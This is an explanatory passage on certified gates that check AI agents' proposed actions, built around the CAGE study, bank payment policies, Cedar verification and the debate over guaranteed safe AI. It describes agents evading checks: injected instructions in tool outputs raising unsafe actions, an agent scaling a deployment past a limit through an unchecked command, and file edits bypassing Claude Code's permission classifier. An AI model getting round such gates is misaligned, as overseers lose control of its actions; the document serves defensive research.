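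An exact checker can show that the verifier made no mistake, but the verifier's proof still applies to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the rounded network that actually runs. Murray's theory covers rounding and has a machine-checked proof, but the Python program that applies the theory has no such proof.

### Choices that remain with the bank

Engineers can keep many of these gaps from recurring by attaching to each certificate a digital fingerprint of the model file, the encoder and its settings, the specification and the software version. If any of these changed, the system would reject the certificate until someone reran the proof.

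Software can detect that "out of work" is a new category, but it can't determine whether the term means the same as "unemployed". A person who starts a new job next month might count as one and not the other. In the meantime, the bank has to choose how to handle applicants in the unknown category. Refusing them all could turn away good applicants because a supplier changed its wording, while referring them all to staff takes time and costs money.

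The bank also has to choose the size of the perturbation set. Past payslips can show how often an income was wrong by more than £4,000, but not how much of that risk the bank should accept. A proof also can't reveal that the record went out of date after the check, or that a learned gate (a trained component that allows or refuses actions) doesn't follow the policy it is supposed to enforce.

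## Certified gates for the actions of AI agents

To reach a decision, an AI agent's language model requests information from a tool, such as a credit check, reads the result and proposes an action, such as approving a payment. The model is far beyond exact verification because of its attention layers and the huge number of possible texts. Delattre and colleagues also rule out smoothing a classifier that reads the agent's whole transcript, because small changes to a text can alter its meaning.

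A bank can't rely on the agent to notice a wrong record either. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) injected faults into the tools of agents built on six language models. The agents treated a fault as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool reported an error, but in only 58.8% when the tool returned a well-formed wrong value. Telling them to check every result didn't close this gap. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials without a fault.

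A gate is much easier to verify than the language model. It is a small rule or model that reads the proposed action and the tool's result, which is a typed record with fixed field names and formats. The gate allows the action, refuses it or refers it to a person. The language model can propose any action, but the action runs only if the gate allows it.

### What the gate reads

The gate in *CAGE* receives no free text, so a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output can't influence it directly. In one test by Delattre and colleagues, such instructions raised the share of unsafe actions from 18.7% to 33.3% when a language model acted alone. A prompt designed to resist them made almost no difference. With a typed gate, the share was zero whether or not the instructions were present.

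Hidden text can still change which action the agent proposes. When an attack made the agent switch to a different kind of action, 31% of the unsafe actions got through.

The gate also has to run after the tool returns its result. Many permission systems check only the request, but a request for a credit check looks the same whether the score is good or bad. In tests on generated records from three domains, the safety of an action depended on the returned values in 43% to 46% of matched pairs. A trained model that couldn't see those values was wrong 28% to 33% of the time, compared with less than 1% for one that could.

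### Three ways to certify the numbers

*CAGE* checks each allowed combination of categories as a separate branch, and every branch has to pass. The standard budget allows one wrong category together with a numerical error of up to 0.10 on rescaled fields. The wrong category could be an outdated source label, the wrong version of a policy, or a status that changed between reading and acting.

There are three versions, which differ only in how they test the numbers.

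**CAGE-Exact** works when the policy is a written rule made up of linear limits. It reads the limits from the policy's source code and applies the worst-case formula for weighted sums in every branch. If the code contains anything else, such as a product of two numerical fields, it reports the policy as unsupported. In tests, CAGE-Exact agreed with Open Policy Agent (OPA), a widely used engine for running written policies, on all 200,000 generated records and correctly rejected all 20 unsupported policies.

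**CAGE-Lip** is for policies that exist only as examples of past decisions. It trains a network whose score can change by at most 1 for each unit of change in the numbers. A positive score means "allow", so a score above 0.10 can't become negative after an error of up to 0.10 in the numbers. If the network scores the payment 0.13 as a credit check but 0.08 as a sanctions screen, the second branch fails and the gate doesn't allow the payment.

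**CAGE-RS** relies on randomized smoothing, so it works with any trained model. It normally uses 2,000 noisy copies per branch and requires a guaranteed approval share of at least 90% under the worst numerical error.

| Version | What the certificate covers | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| CAGE-Exact | the policy itself | under 0.001 ms for a single limit |
| CAGE-Lip | the trained network | 7–17 ms |
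| CAGE-RS | the smoothed version of a trained model | 10–132 ms |

Even the slowest version adds little to the roughly 2.5 seconds that the language model takes to respond.

### Why a sound gate must refuse some safe actions

In the payment example, the observed score of 0.46 is acceptable whether it came from a credit check (limit 0.60) or a sanctions screen (limit 0.52). The gate still has to refuse the payment, and no better algorithm would change this.

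Write m for the distance from the observed numbers to the nearest numbers at which the action would be unsafe, under the least favourable allowed categories. If m is less than ε, the perturbation set contains an unsafe record. That record could be the true one, so a gate that allowed the action wouldn't be sound. Every sound gate must therefore satisfy

share of actions allowed ≤ share of actions with m ≥ ε.

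For the payment, m = 0.52 − 0.46 = 0.06, which is less than 0.10. The gate can allow scores only up to 0.42.

The bank can raise this figure by reducing the uncertainty. If a second query confirms that the score came from a credit check, the sanctions branch no longer applies and the gate can allow scores up to 0.50. A fresher score with an error of at most 0.02 would have the same effect even if the source remained uncertain.

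CAGE-Exact allows everything that a sound gate can allow, while smoothing needs an extra margin. Suppose the trained model reproduces the policy's limit perfectly. A record at distance m then gets a share Φ(m/σ) of approvals, and the worst error reduces this to Φ((m − ε)/σ). For the reduced share to reach the required level τ, the distance must satisfy

m ≥ ε + σΦ⁻¹(τ).

With the paper's settings (σ = 0.10 and τ = 0.90), the required distance is 0.228 even with unlimited samples. The gate would block any payment with a score above 0.29.

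### What the gates allowed

Delattre and colleagues tested the gates on 10,000 records based on real card payments, with a policy they wrote for OPA. Of these, 6,032 were safe as observed but unsafe after some allowed change, so a sound gate had to refuse them.

| Gate | Share of the 6,032 records allowed |
|---|---|
| exact check of the observed record, using OPA | 100% |
| ordinary trained gate | 99.3% |
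| language model as judge | 92% |
| language model told about the possible errors | 44% on average |
| CAGE-Lip | 1.5% |
| CAGE-RS | 0% |
| CAGE-Exact | 0% |

The first row shows 100% because the researchers selected only records that were safe as observed. The informed language model allowed anywhere from none to all of the records across three paraphrases of the same instruction. A larger model allowed up to 61% with one wording and none with the other two.

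The French housing rules gave a similar result. A check of the observed record granted all 1,773 cases that fail only the joint check, while CAGE-Exact granted none, so real rules can create such cases. But the category in these rules is the geographical zone, and the study gives no evidence that software often gets it wrong.

The researchers also connected the gate to running systems. Without the gate, Marble, an open-source engine for fraud and money-laundering decisions, recorded all 100 of the agent's unsafe approvals. With the gate it recorded none, and all 100 safe control payments still went through. In another test, a registry listed an outdated, looser limit for a computing cluster. All four language models submitted a deployment that broke the real limit, and the gate blocked it each time.

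#### How much work is left for people

A gate that refuses everything is sound but useless, so the share of ordinary traffic it allows also matters. CAGE-Exact cleared 57% of card payments and 46% of decisions based on server readings. (The 6,032 unsafe-to-allow records can't reflect ordinary card traffic, because 60% unsafe and 57% cleared would add up to more than 100%.) The learned versions cleared between 2% and 14%. A bank with 10,000 proposed payments a day would send about 4,300 to staff if the gate cleared 57%, but 9,800 if it cleared 2%, in which case the agent would save them little work.

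These percentages come from different datasets, so the gap between them isn't due only to learning a policy. In a test of all three versions on the same policies, CAGE-Exact allowed every decision that was safe throughout the budget, CAGE-Lip allowed about 65% of them and CAGE-RS allowed 1.6%. CAGE-RS used only 800 noisy copies per branch in that test, which partly explains its poor result.

An attacker could also overload the reviewers. Simulated attackers raised the share of refusals from 41% to 99% by choosing records close to the limits. No unsafe action got through, but a real payment service would hardly function with that many refusals.

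### When a learned gate gets the policy wrong

In the test with 6,032 records, CAGE-Lip allowed 1.5% of them. Of all the approvals it certified, 8.2% were for records that some permitted change would make unsafe under the real policy.

The certificates were still valid for the network, whose output stayed "allow" throughout each budget, but the network had learned the policy imperfectly. For example, if the sanctions limit is 0.52 and a network has learned 0.55, a score of 0.44 is 0.11 below the learned limit and passes the test for errors of up to 0.10. With an error of 0.10, the true score could be 0.54, which the network would allow but the policy wouldn't.

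A more precise verifier doesn't fix this. The researchers used a MILP to certify every decision of a trained gate that was stable throughout the budget, which took about 1.7 seconds per record. In one of three domains, 0.85% of the resulting approvals broke the policy. CAGE-Lip had no such errors on the same gate, probably because it also refused many borderline cases.

The problem is worse when no written policy exists to compare with. In one experiment, the "policy" was whether a card payment later turned out to be fraudulent, and the trained gate predicted this only moderately well, with an AUC of 0.72. CAGE-Lip allowed 72% of the legitimate payments. But when an attacker could choose the worst allowed change to each record, it let through 41% of the fraud, hardly better than the roughly 48% for an ordinary gate. CAGE-RS let through only 4.4%, but it allowed just 40% of the legitimate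 payments. This result was measured on past fraud, and the certificate doesn't guarantee it for new cases.

A bank can reduce the mismatch by giving the gate only the fields that the policy uses. A smoothed gate with 100 numerical fields, of which only five mattered, matched the policy on 74% of records. With just those five fields, it matched on 98%.

Auditing past approvals can reveal when a learned gate starts to drift from the policy. In simulations, an automatic monitor detected every large shift in 15 of 18 settings. It detected a gate that was slightly too permissive only 33% to 67% of the time, even with its more sensitive alarm threshold.

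### Old data and other errors outside the budget

Delattre and colleagues estimated the budget by injecting seven kinds of fault into the software that assembles records. Wrong source labels, wrong policy versions and outdated status labels each changed exactly one category. Two other faults usually moved the numbers beyond the budget. Format errors stayed within it in only 13% to 18% of cases, and cache collisions, where the software returns data stored for something else, almost never did. The bank has to catch both kinds of fault with ordinary checks on formats and identities.

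The most serious limit is the age of the data. The researchers compared records for the same payment card at different times and found that after about 10 seconds, the 95th-percentile change exceeded the budget of 0.10.

| Age of the data | 95th-percentile change | Unsafe actions allowed by the whole system |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 0.174 | 1.8% |
| 30 minutes | 0.239 | 3.4% |
| 120 days | 0.306 | 7.1% |

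None of these errors contradicts a certificate, because the true record lay outside the set that the certificate covered. A finer test found error rates of 3% to 5% for data between 30 and 90 seconds old, so the 1.8% may be too low. None of the time limits under a minute that had enough data brought the rate below 1%. The researchers therefore recommend recomputing the score as part of each decision.

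The bank could increase the budget instead, but a budget of 0.306 would lower the highest acceptable score in the payment example from 0.42 to 0.21. Two purchases on one card can also differ for reasons unrelated to age, so a bank should measure how quickly its own scores change before setting a limit.

The gate also relies on the software that builds the typed record being accurate. When the researchers made this software assign the wrong source 40% of the time, the share of unsafe approvals reached 1.7%. When the tool itself misreported a score by a large enough amount, the gate allowed every unsafe action.

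The experiments show that checking only the observed record can fail, but no one knows how often these faults matter in deployed agents. The researchers searched registries listing 5,002 tools for AI agents and found 31 whose results might feed a limit that depends on the data's source. None of the 31 documented such a limit.

The certificate covers one decision at a time. If a rule caps each refund at £500, an agent could issue twenty refunds of £450 and pass every check. To prevent this, the bank could add the running total to the record and prove an invariant for it, as in the credit-line example. *CAGE* doesn't do this, and it doesn't certify the agent's choice of tool either.

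### Proving things about the policy

CAGE-Exact assumes that the written policy is correct. Policy languages such as Cedar let a bank check the policy itself. *Cedar* (2024) describes this open-source language, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) developed for deciding who may do what. Each rule permits or forbids an action under stated conditions, which can mix categories and numbers. For example, a bank might permit refunds when the account is verified and the amount is below £500.

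Cedar allows a request only if at least one "permit" rule applies and no "forbid" rule does, so it refuses a request that no rule mentions. But *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains that Cedar ignores a rule that causes an error during evaluation. If a "forbid" rule fails because a field is missing, it blocks nothing. Cedar's validator is meant to catch such mistakes beforehand by comparing the rules with a schema, which lists the allowed types of user, action and data.

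To analyse a policy, a program translates it into a formula for an SMT solver. The bank can then check whether the policy could permit a refund of £500 or more, and the solver either proves that it can't or returns a request for such a refund that the policy would permit. The bank can also check that a rewritten policy is equivalent to the old one, by having the solver look for a request that one allows and the other refuses. The translation is sound and complete because the designers left out features that would have made exact analysis impossible.

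An error in the translation could still produce a false proof, so the developers wrote the translation in the proof assistant Lean and proved it correct. *SymCert* extends this approach to new kinds of analysis. It also turns the solver's counterexamples, which can be infinite mathematical objects, into finite requests that Cedar can run.

These tools now control real agents. In March 2026, AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced a service that checks an agent's tool requests against Cedar policies before they reach the tools. The gateway blocks all actions by default, and policies allow specific ones. Staff can describe a rule in plain English, and the service converts it to Cedar. According to AWS, automated reasoning flags rules that are too permissive, too restrictive or impossible to satisfy. It can't detect that someone typed £500 when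 they meant £50. *AutoCedar* (2026) also uses a verifier to guide AI agents as they write Cedar policies.

OPA is more general than Cedar and has its own language, Rego. In the Cedar paper's evaluation, Cedar was far faster than Rego and, in the researchers' subjective judgement, at least as readable. For CAGE-Exact, the choice of language matters less than whether the policy contains only categories and linear limits.

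A proof about a Cedar policy covers every possible request but assumes that each request's contents are true. If the source label is out of date, Cedar will follow the policy but apply the wrong limit. *CAGE* covers the case where the label is wrong but doesn't check whether the policy makes sense, so a bank could use both.

CAGE-Exact may not need a separate gate, because for a linear policy it is equivalent to the same policy with tighter limits. In the payment example, the highest credit-check score allowed drops from 0.60 to 0.42. An engine that can express the original limits could usually enforce the tighter ones too. An existing solver could then check that the tighter policy never allows an action that the original would refuse after a permitted error.

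### Enforcing rules while the agent runs

Other tools focus on stopping an agent at the right moment. *AgentSpec* (2025) introduced a small language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent starts a financial transaction, a rule can check whether the amount exceeds a threshold and, if so, ask the user to confirm. The language has versions for agents that write code, control robots and drive cars. *VeriGuard* (2025) generates a policy, formally verifies it in advance and then checks each action against it.

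Both tools evaluate the record as observed, so Delattre and colleagues infer that they would allow every case in which only a combination of errors makes the action unsafe. Tighter limits would also solve the problem here, but someone would have to work out what those limits should be.

*ToolGate* (2026) adds a check after the tool has run. Each tool has a contract that states what must be true before the call and what must be true of the result. On a benchmark of complex tasks, the contracts stopped 29.4% of calls:

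| Reason for stopping the call | Share of all calls |
|---|---|
| invented value or identifier | 8.4% |
| wrong format | 5.1% |
| an earlier step was missing | 4.1% |
| empty result | 6.3% |
| result broke a condition on its meaning | 3.7% |
| inconsistent update | 1.8% |

The contracts evidently catch many mistakes that an agent would otherwise act on. But a rejection rate doesn't show how many dangerous calls the contracts missed or how many harmless ones they stopped.

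Any of these tools can fail if the agent can cause the same effect through an action the tool doesn't check. In one of the *CAGE* experiments, a policy limited the size of a new deployment on a computing cluster but didn't check the command for enlarging an existing one, so an agent could create a small deployment and then scale it past the limit. Delattre and colleagues also cite a 2026 stress test of the automatic permission mode in Claude Code. That test reported a false-negative rate of 81%, and one cause was that some file edits bypassed the classifier.

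### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want gates like these to control much more powerful AI systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues propose that such systems have a quantitative safety guarantee, which needs three parts. A *world model* describes how the system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

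*CAGE* is a very small example of this design. Its world model is the list of possible errors in a record, its specification is the payment policy, and its verifier is the test applied in each branch.

The main argument for the approach is that testing can't cover every input or situation in which people will use an AI system. A capable AI might also find weaknesses that testers missed. Steve Omohundro, one of the paper's authors, agrees that verifying large transformers directly is unlikely to be practical. He instead wants a gatekeeper to require a proof with every solution the AI proposes. Finding the proof may be hard, but checking it takes little computation and doesn't require trusting the AI.

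Critics doubt the other two parts. Andrew Dickson argues that a proof applies to a mathematical description and that nobody can describe the most worrying situations accurately enough. For instance, proving that a DNA synthesis machine can't produce anything harmful would require predicting how a new virus affects the human body. Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* and adds that building verified software is useful but doesn't replace work on the safety of AI itself.

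*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Nora Ammann, argues that a world model can be imprecise as long as it errs on the side of caution. It might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees, not the exact value. For DNA, Ammann suggests checking whether any protein made by a virus could help it enter a human cell, and blocking the sequence if so. This would also block some useful gene therapies. Omohundro proposes a simpler solution, in which the machine would make only sequences that a biosafety board has already approved.

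Both answers make the proof easier by refusing more actions, much as the gate in *CAGE* must refuse more when the range of possible errors is wider. Whether enough useful actions remain has to be measured. For card payments with a simple written rule, 57% remained, but nobody has a comparable figure for DNA synthesis. Omohundro's list also leaves the hardest judgement, which sequences are safe, to the board.

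Ammann accepts that the approach works best where the science is well understood, as in electrical grids and supply chains, and that it is a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what individual people will do. By this standard, a bank could hope to guarantee that an agent never issues an unauthorised refund, but not that a borrower will repay.

In a comment on the reply, Hatfield-Dodds called the programme "vaporware" and asked for a working demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates point to narrow, well-understood domains to argue that guarantees are feasible, but to advanced AI in general to argue that guarantees are necessary. Hatfield-Dodds also called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but entirely pointless for anyone who believed they had a guarantee.

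The complaint about scope is fair, and *CAGE* doesn't address it, because approving payments under a written policy is such a narrow domain. The point about monitoring is weaker. In the stale-data experiment, the system as a whole allowed up to 7.1% unsafe actions even though every certificate was valid. A monitor that rejected old records would have prevented many of these errors by checking an assumption that the proof relied on.

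ARIA, a British government research agency, started the Safeguarded AI programme under Dalrymple to put guaranteed safe AI into practice, but the programme has since changed course. One of its original aims was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified gatekeepers. According to ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme dropped its plan to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire the necessary skills anyway. In May 2026, Ammann, by then the programme's director, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme moved £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof, and chose cybersecurity as its first application. In an earlier US programme, formally verified software components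 had withstood sustained attacks by security experts, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew.

Ammann now also agrees with the critics that much of the remaining difficulty lies in the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to understand and check. Trust depends increasingly on these as AI takes over more of the search for proofs. The programme is funding tools to look for hidden assumptions and surprising consequences in a specification, and research on how the people affected could agree on acceptable risks.
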